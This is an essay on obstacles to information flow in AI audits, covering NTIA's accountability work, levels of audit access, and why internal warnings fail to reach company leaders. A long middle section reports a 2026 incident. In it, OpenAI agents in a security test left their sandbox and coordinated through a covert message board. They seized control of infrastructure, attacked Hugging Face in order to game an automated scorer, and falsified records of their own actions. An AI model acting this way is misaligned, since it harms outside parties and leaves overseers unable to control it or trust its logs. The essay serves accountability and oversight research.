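# Obstacles to information flow for AI audits: internal escalation and outside access

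## What does an AI audit need to know, and who holds that information?

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the company running it, against a stated claim, standard or law. Auditors try to find out, for example, whether a hiring tool discriminates or whether a chatbot's safeguards work as its maker promised. They can judge only what somebody shows them or what their own tests uncover, and private companies hold much of the evidence. In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, asked for public comment on this problem. In question 21 of the 34 in its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), NTIA asked what obstructs the flow of information needed for accountability, "either within an organization or to outside examiners", and which policies might make it easier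 for researchers and other third parties to access the inputs of audits.

The inputs of an AI audit are everything an auditor needs to reach a finding, including prompts sent to the model, documents, logs, training data, interviews with staff, time and computing power. NTIA published *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) in March 2024, after its staff had read more than 1,440 comments responding to its questions. The report also treats the audit itself as an input, because regulators, courts and customers act on the audit's results. It describes accountability as a chain in which disclosure and access feed evaluations, and evaluations feed liability, regulation and market choices. Any gaps in the auditor's information therefore carry through to a court that relies on the audit.

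### What counts as an audit, and who conducts one

The term "audit" had no settled meaning when NTIA requested comments. NTIA observed that "assessment" often meant a company's review of its own system and "audit" an outside review at one point in time, but that writers used both words loosely. *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's Request for Comment* (2023), from the nonprofit research institute Data & Society, defines an audit as a check of whether a system functions properly when measured against a developer's claim, an independent standard, the terms of a contract, or criteria from a field of research. An impact assessment, by contrast, examines how the system affects the people around it. The two are hard to separate in practice. For example, checking whether a hiring tool complies with a law against discriminatory hiring requires looking at what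 happens to applicants.

An auditor may also need information about the company that develops the software. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine whole companies, including their information security, their internal use of AI and how they make safety decisions. Their proposal covers developers of frontier systems, which they define as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best available. They argue that a model can do harm even if its developer never releases it, and that testing one model in isolation cannot reveal how the company manages risk.

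How much of that list an auditor can get depends heavily on who the auditor is. Internal audits are done by the company's own staff, either the team that built the system or a separate one. Goodman would not call these audits, because she reserves the word for independent evaluations. Internal auditors have the easiest access of anyone, but they have trouble afterwards, when they must persuade their own superiors.

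An invited evaluator is an outside person or body that examines a system under an agreement with its developer. The agreement sets what the evaluator can see and publish. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually write these agreements case by case, that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An embedded evaluator goes further, working inside the company with access close to that of its staff. One commenter told NTIA that banking offers a precedent, since the New York Federal Reserve places a team within every major bank in the city.

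An independent researcher has no agreement with the developer and works from the public product and published documents. The developer can't tone down the researcher's conclusions, but it also doesn't have to answer the researcher's questions. Most third-party assessments still rely on public information and products, according to Brundage and colleagues, who consider such work valuable but insufficient.

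### The inputs and their holders

*Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation*, a chapter of NTIA's 2024 report, lists documentation, data, code and models as the core of what an audit needs. Evaluators will often also need the surrounding software to run the model as it runs in real use, and they may need to know how the company makes decisions about design, testing and release. Commenters told the agency that lack of access to these things was one of the chief barriers to accountability. Brundage and colleagues add records of how a company allocates its computing power, and interviews with staff.

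These inputs are scattered. In a typical case the holders are roughly as follows.

| Audit input | Usual holder |
|---|---|
| Ability to query the system | The developer or vendor; for a public product, anyone with an account |
| Model weights, internal activations, source code | The developer's engineers |
| Training data, and records of its origin and selection | The developer's engineers; sometimes a data supplier or a customer |
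| Logs and version histories | Engineers at the developer, at the firm using the system, or at both |
| Results of internal tests | The testing team and its managers |
| Reasons for releasing or delaying a system | Managers, top executives and the board |
| Outcomes, complaints and incidents in use | The firm using the system |
| Unwritten knowledge of faults and shortcuts | Individual members of staff |

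An audit of a hiring tool may need information from both the company that uses it and the vendor that sold it. Suppose a retailer buys software to rank job applicants, and an auditor has to check it against the four-fifths rule, a US benchmark under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group rate. If the tool passes 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70, and the tool fails. The auditor can calculate this from the retailer's records without seeing the model. But to explain the failure, the auditor needs the training data and the design choices, which the vendor holds and the retailer may have no right to obtain.

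NTIA anticipated this case in question 22, noting that a vendor may have data that the audited firm lacks. It also raised the possibility that the vendor deliberately limited its data collection to protect privacy, or that the tool is too new to have any history. A right of access does not help in those cases, because the data does not exist.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes the usual levels of access to the system itself. With black-box access, the auditor can send queries and see only the outputs. With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some internal values, such as the probabilities behind an output. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and activations (the values it computes while handling a query), and can retrain the model to see what changes.

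Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how a company built and deployed the system, including its methods, documentation, data and internal test results. Access to the model cannot replace this information. By their account, an auditor with full white-box access and nothing else cannot evaluate the training data or the developer's methods. The weights also don't record how the company decided to release the system.

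How much access an auditor needs depends partly on the question. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) allows that inputs and outputs may be enough for a researcher checking whether an application has produced unlawful discrimination. Commenters wanted much more access for assessing the damage a malicious user could do with an advanced language model. One argued that auditors should be able to simulate the position of somebody who had stolen the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, arguing that it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that black-box access is too little for a rigorous audit, since auditors with less access miss faults that others would find.

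Sources do not always apply the labels "white box" and "grey box" consistently. Researchers audited the candidate-screening software of pymetrics, a hiring-technology company, with the company's cooperation. NTIA cites this as an example of a "white box" audit, but *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a study of audits in the European Union, classes it as grey-box. A reader of an audit report therefore learns more from a list of what the auditors saw than from the label.

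### The route of a finding

Even when the information an audit needs exists and its holder is known, it still has to be passed on. For example, an engineer at the vendor might notice that the hiring tool marks down applicants with gaps in their employment, which is likely to disadvantage mothers. That finding has to get through several stages before it reaches the public, and it can be stopped at any of them.

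1. Somebody has to notice. If the vendor kept no logs, or if the telling evidence is in the retailer's files, the fault may go unseen.
2. The engineer has to tell a manager. The engineer may think the matter trivial, fear the consequences, or not know whom to tell.
3. The manager has to tell senior leadership, meaning the top executives and the board. The manager may repair the symptom quietly or pass on a milder version.
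4. The company has to tell an outside examiner. The contract may put the subject out of scope, or the examiner may never learn that a relevant document exists and so never ask for it.
5. The examiner has to tell the public. The company may have the right to delay the report, to redact it or to keep it private.

The second and third steps make up internal escalation, in which staff who notice a concern pass it up to people with authority to act. The fourth and fifth steps are the outside half of NTIA's question. The two halves are connected because an examiner who speaks only to executives learns only what reached them. Brundage and colleagues therefore have good reason to include staff interviews on their list, since an examiner who interviews the engineer can learn about a concern directly at the second step.

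Outsiders have little way to tell whether an audit found no problems or the company suppressed them. Data & Society warned that a company may withhold unflattering assessments unless it firmly commits at the outset to publishing them. Brundage and colleagues likewise complain that public information seldom shows whether somebody softened or withheld a negative finding. They would accept public summaries or redacted versions, provided that the full report goes to the board, to executives and in some cases to regulators. Sending the full report to the board also helps inside the company, because it bypasses any manager who knew of a problem and didn't report it.

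Findings also enter the company from outside. An independent researcher who discovers a fault has to report it to the company, where the report joins the same queue as the engineer's.

### Push, pull, and gaps in both directions

NTIA's *Information Flow* (2024) describes two ways for information to reach people outside a company. The company can publish it, in reports or in model cards (short standard descriptions of a model and its limits), or outsiders can get it through access to the system. The report recommends a mix of both, partly compulsory and partly voluntary, within the limits of intellectual property, privacy and security. Because developers keep changing their systems, NTIA wanted the published material kept current and thought access might also have to be continuous.

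When a company pushes information, it chooses what to share, and Data & Society feared that relying on developers' documentation would lead to selective disclosure. An examiner who pulls information makes that choice instead, but must know what to ask for and have permission to ask. An auditor can learn from a model card that a safety test took place, and can run the test again if given access.

NTIA describes information gaps on both sides, between AI developers and those who use their systems. An employer using a hiring tool may need to know whether the people in the training data resemble its own applicants, and only the developer has that information. To deal with the risk of deepfakes, the developer of an image generator needs to hear from others how they have adapted the tool and what has gone wrong. Without that knowledge, a developer may make inaccurate claims about its product in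 good faith. An auditor who examines only one of the two companies misses information the other holds, so the auditor has to decide at the start whose data and whose decisions the audit will cover.

### What NTIA recommended, and what followed

Several of Goodman's eight recommendations involve access. Federal agencies should work with others to improve standard disclosures. They should pay for what researchers need to examine AI systems, including datasets, computing power and tools for studying a system's components without exposing private data or sensitive parts of the model. Where needed, they should require independent evaluation of high-risk systems and the documents it depends on. Government buyers should prefer suppliers who offer documentation, access and freedom to evaluate.

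Goodman doubted that the government could yet require audits of every high-risk system, because the auditing profession was immature, though she expected requirements to help it mature. A number of commenters had asked for a safe harbour to shield researchers from legal claims, but she said only that independent evaluation may depend on protection from liability, "perhaps for researchers". None of the report's eight recommendations deals directly with the other half of question 21, which is how a concern gets from staff to leaders. The closest is that government contractors should adopt sound AI governance.

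The recommendations were not binding. Goodman had presented them as a follow-on to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, according to the US Code notes in Counsel Stack's *FEDERAL · 15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The new administration's AI Action Plan set out to remove regulation but kept evaluation as a stated aim, promising to build an "AI evaluations ecosystem", according to a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings, *White House Releases AI Action Plan*.

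In December 2025 the president ordered the Secretary of Commerce to list "onerous" state AI laws, including any that might violate the Constitution by compelling developers to disclose information (Federal Register, 2025). The order told the head of NTIA, which had asked in 2023 how to get more information from AI companies, to make states with listed laws ineligible for part of the money left over in a federal broadband programme. This gave the agency a role in discouraging some of the state laws that require such disclosure. The order also told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

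The extent of the funding threat was still unclear in the autumn of 2026. That September, NTIA invited new proposals for broadband construction but left other uses of the money to later guidance (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). States were still waiting for that guidance at the end of the month, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most capable models (the laws are compared in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

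## Where was information lost in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, and OpenAI had meant to confine them to a closed test environment. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of these agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI didn't realise until 20 July that its agents were responsible, although some of its staff had seen related behaviour almost eight weeks earlier.

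OpenAI and outside researchers it had invited in each published an account of the incident on 26 August. This section needs both accounts because information was lost within the company before the attack, and again between the company and outsiders who tried to find out what had happened.

### The warnings, by date

The internal dates come from OpenAI's published technical report. On 12 May, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another in an internal software store. By 26 May, some had also reached the internet from environments where OpenAI had blocked it. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the store as a message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not named the team or explained what it did next.

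On 27 June a security monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and found that agents were using the software store to post messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

A week later, the agents' heavy use of the store made it unavailable. Responders investigated on 5 July and found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the system and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The rebuild also cleared the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had regained internet access and set up a new board.

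According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time of the July repair that the message board existed, or understand why communication between agents mattered. This is the clearest loss of information in the case, because responders had identified the board on 27 June, eight days earlier. The leaders treated the July outage as a security hole to patch, without knowing that the agents were cooperating. Knowing about the board might not have changed their response, however, since the June responders knew about it and still let the test run.

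The last delay was between the two companies. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a new alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests, and the next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. Each company held part of the evidence, and they made the connection on the day they shared it. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

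### Who was told, and what changed

It is unclear whether anyone senior heard about the May and June observations. OpenAI's statement about what its leaders did not know covers only one group of leaders in early July. OpenAI has not disclosed whom the May team told, or whether anyone reviewed the advice to keep the June test running. Top executives appear in its account only after the discovery on 19 and 20 July, when the response teams began reporting to them regularly. OpenAI said that the technical report covered technical lessons, and that the company was still separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

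OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. It was franker in a shorter post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), where it wrote that they "should have" and conceded that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident.

A more general warning did reach top executives, according to a New York Times article quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The newspaper reported that two employees emailed them months before the incident because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. If that is right,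 executives did not act on a general concern about monitoring, and the specific evidence that would have supported it stayed with the teams that found it.

OpenAI has since announced changes that address several of these gaps. It is adding a protocol for misbehaving models to its incident response plan, with severity levels that determine when staff must escalate. The triggers include unauthorised coordination between agents, which the May team had seen. The protocol will also cover concerns that employees notice themselves, name the teams that must respond, and specify who can stop a test or approve its restart. For the most serious automated alerts, responders should pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the burden of proof would have been on those who wanted the June test to continue.

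The company also extended its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning, which it had not applied to these tests. It estimates that the current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The published outline of the protocol does not specify when staff must inform top executives or the board. OpenAI put its repairs through its existing safety governance, which includes a board-level committee, but this oversight came after the incident.

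By early October OpenAI had also fired safety staff involved in investigating the incident, so some of the people with first-hand knowledge of the investigation no longer work there. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three former employees published a letter answering allegations about the firings, and that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. The dispute does not establish that OpenAI punished anybody for raising concerns.

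### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. The three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they estimated was worth roughly $400,000.

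On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the design of the test contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. It also set the dates, saying that agents first gained administrator access to the software store on 26 June and last meaningfully attacked Hugging Face on 13 July. Nearly all the evidence came from 7 July onwards. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the store was rebuilt, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps from the days in between.

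These limits excluded the agents' behaviour in May, their later takeover of parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI's investigation process, safeguards and planned repairs. As a result, nobody outside OpenAI examined the internal warnings. The account of who knew what in May, June and early July is OpenAI's own, and METR notes that checking the claims in OpenAI's report was out of scope.

The investigators could not run the model behind most of the attack, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the agents had written, but could not test whether the same model would behave better or worse in a slightly different situation.

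The investigators also had far too much to read. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered the other 5% or so of the attacking agents. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time. It missed a large amount of data while preparing one chart, and it once reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. They said that an investigation like this could not have been done in the time available without AI help.

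METR and Redwood had the right to publish a description of the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public. OpenAI also suggested changes to structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators accepted some of them. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than a hundred verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish thirty, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI removed some context about how the main model was trained and used.

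The report's first page states that, except where the text notes otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." This partly answers Data & Society's worry about suppressed findings, because the investigators assure readers that the report mentions every important redaction. But the statement covers only material the investigators had seen, which leaves out any evidence that OpenAI never gave them.

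### What the later data changed

The original plan was a single two-day visit. The investigators started with a partial copy of the message board and about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts. The full copy of the board, with 1.2 million entries, arrived late on the last day. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

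On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data but offered to go ahead without it if they could state the limitation clearly. OpenAI chose to go ahead without the broader data because reconstructing everything they had asked for would take substantial extra time. It invited them back that week to ask how the existing datasets had been put together and to continue their analysis.

During this second visit, the investigators measured what was missing by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages related to the attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 such messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then collected a much larger set of transcripts and invited the investigators back for a third visit, on 15 and 16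 August. With the larger set, they traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that had produced them, and six more to a likely agent.

After the second visit, they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. Greenblatt wrote that their understanding of what had happened, and of what the agents were collectively trying to do, "shifted greatly" on the last visit, when they had nearly complete transcripts and could follow large joint projects from start to finish. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

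They also found that agents had falsified parts of the records of their own actions, which an earlier search had missed. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained falsified entries. The ones they found were all small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. This matters for any audit that depends on logs, because the agents under investigation had been able to tamper with theirs.

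OpenAI and the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, gave different motives for the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI described the agents as trying to steal solutions to the test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already generate the answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate to it. OpenAI came closer to this account in its shorter post, where it acknowledged that most of the agents already had the correct answer. To prevent a repeat, a company would need to know which account is right, because hiding the answers more carefully would not stop agents that already have them.

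### Two readings of the arrangement

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, gave OpenAI credit for bringing in respected researchers. But they objected that the company, which had built the model and had a great deal at stake, "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". They allowed that there might be legitimate reasons for the limits but did not think OpenAI should set them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, went further and refused to call it independent, arguing that METR and Redwood depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to the next incident and so have a reason to avoid displeasing it.

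The investigators partly confirm that worry. In a footnote, they write that METR relies on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. These considerations affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

The investigators also thought OpenAI had treated them well, and called the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI had shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, made staff available during a busy period, including nine researchers whom they interviewed in some depth, and twice asked them back to address weaknesses they had pointed out. OpenAI did respond to criticism, and its widening of access suggests that the investigation was not only for show. But the critics' point about control still stands, because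 OpenAI decided whether to grant each extension. Cotra, one of the investigators, said afterwards that nobody should have to rely on companies to bring in outsiders or share data voluntarily.

Similarly, OpenAI's explanation for locking the model answers the charge that it withheld from outsiders something its own researchers were using. Locking the model may also have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented experiments that the investigators would have run.

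### How far the investigation met METR's own criteria

The day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published its view of what an independent investigation of such an incident should cover. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the investigation should first establish the extent and nature of the misbehaviour and then find its root causes. METR also listed the access that investigators would need. The table compares those criteria with what happened.

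| METR's criterion | The OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and under what conditions | Answered, with some details of the main model's training redacted |
| Which safeguards were active | Partly answered; their effectiveness was out of scope |
| How the agents' reasoning developed | Answered for the dates in scope |
| Whether agents deceived people | Answered tentatively: many attempts to fool the automated scorer, few aimed at people |
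| Whether agents colluded | Answered in detail |
| Whether they would have done worse in other circumstances | Out of scope |
| Whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour | Out of scope |
| Whether the planned repairs would work | Out of scope |
| Access to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Access to complete transcripts | Nearly complete by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
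| Searches of the training data | Not part of the investigation |

The investigation covered the first part of METR's list well and hardly touched the second. METR had allowed for this, saying that a full inquiry might take weeks or months and that a narrower one could get basic facts to the public sooner. The report is a good preliminary investigation by that standard, but it is not a root-cause investigation, and the public has only OpenAI's account of the causes. OpenAI found that cheating had increased during training runs that contributed to the main model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. METR wanted outsiders to be able to search training data for this kind of evidence, and ideally to remove parts of the data and see whether the behaviour changed.

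The investigators also could not ask whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of other cases. According to Fortune (2026), Ryan said the company had refused to answer. He made this public in September, after news that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki. By then, state officials had begun to use powers that the invited investigators lacked. Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other attorneys general had asked the company to preserve its internal documents, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026).

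## Why do warnings inside a company fail to reach its leaders?

OpenAI has said little about why news of the agents' message board did not reach the leaders who dealt with the July outage. Researchers have studied such failures in ordinary workplaces for decades, and among people who build AI since at least 2019. They describe several causes, and more than one can affect the same warning.

### Reluctance and silence

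People dislike delivering bad news even when they are not to blame for it. Psychologists call this the MUM effect, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages", and trace it to experiments that Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser published in 1970. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser wanted to show that people hesitate to share news simply because it is bad. They therefore tried to rule out other explanations, such as how the recipient had treated the messenger, any working relationship between them, and any obvious reward or punishment for speaking. *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008) calls the reluctance a robust finding.

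People can be reluctant to pass on bad news even to strangers. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes an experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. Each card carried good or bad news of high or low importance. Finders returned more of the cards with good news, but only when the news was important, and not in Madrid. If the same holds at work, the most important warnings may be the hardest to deliver, though an engineer, unlike a passenger who finds a postcard, has a duty to report.

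A later experiment with 309 people, *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, found the same reluctance whether the recipient made contact face to face, by text message or by email. This reluctance fitted a private fear of upsetting the recipient better than concern for the messenger's own image. An anonymous reporting form might therefore remove the fear of blame but leave some of the discomfort.

Employees who raise concerns may also risk losing their jobs. In *Sounds of Silence*, a summary of their 2000 paper, Morrison and Milliken argue that most of a workforce may keep quiet about a problem everybody can see because staff come to share the beliefs that speaking up is dangerous and that it changes nothing. Of the working MBA students they interviewed, 85% had at some time felt unable to raise a concern at work. Milliken and two colleagues later interviewed 40 employees of knowledge companies,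 most of whom had kept concerns from their supervisors. The belief that speaking up would make no difference was the third most common reason, according to NYU Stern's *Research in the News*.

Managers help to create these beliefs. Morrison and Milliken argue that managers feel threatened by criticism, and trust it less when it comes from below. They may then stop asking for it, or show annoyance when they receive it. Staff conclude that criticism is unwelcome and keep quiet, and the managers mistake their silence for agreement. For example, a director at a large technology company said in an interview for a study of AI ethics work that he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team. He explained that the company was well managed and "issues like that rarely surface", although academics had repeatedly criticised it for racial bias in its algorithms.

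Staff may also overestimate the danger of speaking up, because they see what happened to a colleague but not why. Morrison and Milliken give the example of a dissenter who misses a promotion, after which a rumour spreads that the company punishes dissent. A dismissal could have this effect whatever its real grounds. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026 said they were fired for their warnings, which the company denied (AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026)). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers also said the dismissals would make the remaining safety staff afraid to raise concerns, as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) reports. A letter from dismissed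 colleagues is weak evidence of what the remaining staff feel, but most of those staff cannot examine the case and will have to judge the risk from its outcome.

### How a message changes on the way up

People who do speak up often adapt the message to the listener. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible AI staff at technology companies, who tried to find and reduce harms such as discrimination. One interviewee hardly ever said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead told them she was there to help them make a better product.

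*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar tactic. A researcher who feared that a facial identification system would be used for surveillance persuaded his managers to build a less ambitious system, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person. He cited a shortage of staff, which may have been the only argument that would have worked. But if his managers had repeated only that argument to the next level, the people there would not have learned of his concern about surveillance.

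None of these researchers followed a single message through several layers of management, so the loss at each layer is unknown. The number of layers could matter, though. In a hypothetical company where each manager who hears a concern has an 80% chance of passing it on, the concern would have a 64% chance of getting past two managers and about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of getting past four.

The calculation assumes that the four managers decide independently, though the same launch deadline may be pressing on all of them. It also assumes that they are as likely to pass on a trivial concern as a grave one. It counts a warning as a success even if it arrives in a much milder form, and as a failure if a manager at the second layer dealt with it properly. Finally, it allows only one route to the company's leaders. If a second employee reported the same problem through four other managers, the chance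 that at least one report reached them would rise to about 65%.

### Concerns that belong to nobody

A warning can also fail to reach leaders because no one is responsible for receiving it. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews from late 2019 with 26 people who did responsible AI work at 19 organisations. More than half worked on it alone, and 11 of the 26 did it on top of their official jobs. One said that colleagues responded to questions about unfair algorithms by asking "Whose job is this?" Another, a data scientist, had seen ethical problems but found it hard to communicate between their managers and the responsible AI team. Several thought that colleagues had listened to their concerns because of their own seniority, which suggests that colleagues would have been less likely to listen to a junior person with the same evidence.

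Information in these companies travelled largely through personal relationships, which reorganisations kept breaking. Ali and colleagues interviewed one person who had three bosses during a three-month internship. He could not find out what others had already tried, so he risked repeating their work. Companies reshuffle often to stay flexible, but doing so also removes the people who would remember that a problem had come up before.

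This makes a pattern harder to notice when each team has only part of the evidence. The OpenAI incident is a clear example, though the interviews do not include one.

### Deadlines, metrics and familiar faults

Most of the product teams described to Ali and colleagues were friendly towards ethics work until it threatened a launch. Product managers controlled the time and money, and teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when any serious objection meant delay. A former employee recalled the usual answer: "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Another said sometimes no vice-president would defend the ethics team if it got in the way of somebody's product. OpenAI's executives gave a similar answer to the two employees who warned them about monitoring, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing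 enough about security* (2026).

Metrics made the problem worse, because companies judged staff on revenue or user numbers and had no comparable number for harm avoided. The job of the intern with three bosses was to find evidence that his company's platform was causing harm in real life. To justify slowing anything down, the evidence had to show that the company would otherwise lose more money than the slowdown would cost. He saw no evidence that strong while he was there. Launches needed no such proof, so they went ahead when a warning was uncertain. This standard is especially hard for safety concerns to meet, because people usually raise them before anything has gone wrong.

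Rakova and colleagues found that bad publicity was the most common reason for action. Some staff had learned to use this in meetings by asking what would happen if the investigative newsroom ProPublica found out.

Deadlines can push people to overlook a fault they recognise, and with repetition they may stop seeing it as a fault. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for this damage, but the shuttles returned safely, and engineers and managers gradually came to treat it as an acceptable risk without anyone having to hide it. By analogy, her account suggests that an auditor should ask when an AI company last changed its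 definition of normal behaviour, as well as whether staff reported departures from it.

### What the studies of AI staff can show

Interviews can show how a warning fails to reach leaders, because the people involved can describe the meeting or the manager's reply, but interviews cannot show how often this happens. Widder and colleagues advertised for people with ethical concerns about their work, then surveyed 115 software engineers in 2022 and interviewed 21 of them. They say their results do not show how common any concern is. Rakova and colleagues found their participants through contacts and recommendations. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many of those who declined cited confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the people with the most serious concerns may be missing.

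The studies also present only the side of the staff who raised warnings. Staff whose warnings led to a quick repair have less reason to volunteer for a study of obstacles, and few of the managers who rejected a warning took part to explain why.

Many of the stories are about warnings that somebody heard and rejected. One engineer in the study by Widder and colleagues reported a possible error in safety simulations for construction cranes. His coworkers, who all wanted the cranes to be safe, investigated at once and found a mistake in the data. On another project, he objected to rounding map coordinates because it could wrongly deny people flood insurance. The client said she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him. Widder and colleagues found that concerns were harder to resolve the more they questioned what the organisation was trying to do. An engineer at a payday lender, for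 example, saw no point in objecting to payday lending.

Pressing a concern was also riskier for staff who needed the salary than for those with savings or no dependants. An employee on a US work visa who lost their job might have to leave the country if they did not find another quickly. A friendly boss did not always help, since some engineers found it harder to confront someone they liked.

Newer work adds survey data but does not fill these gaps. In January 2026, researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo published a survey of 421 software developers, summarised in IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). More than half regretted the social impact of something they had worked on at their current company, and 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain human freedoms. The 74% figure reflects what developers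 expect they would agree to build and does not measure whether they would object first.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examines people who did speak up. Even among them, fear of retaliation or social pressure and doubt that a report would lead to action were each present in 40% to 80% of cases. Reporting harmed the whistleblower's career prospects in roughly half of the cases. As their cases went on, whistleblowers tended to turn to more independent recipients outside the organisation, as one would expect if the internal route had failed them. However, people whose employers dealt with the problem early would seldom become whistleblowers.

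It is also uncertain how far the older findings apply to companies such as OpenAI. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research up to August 2025, found that most studies covered traditional machine learning, such as systems that make predictions, and that generative AI remained badly under-studied. Researchers still struggle to get access to the staff who build it.

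### What contracts forbid

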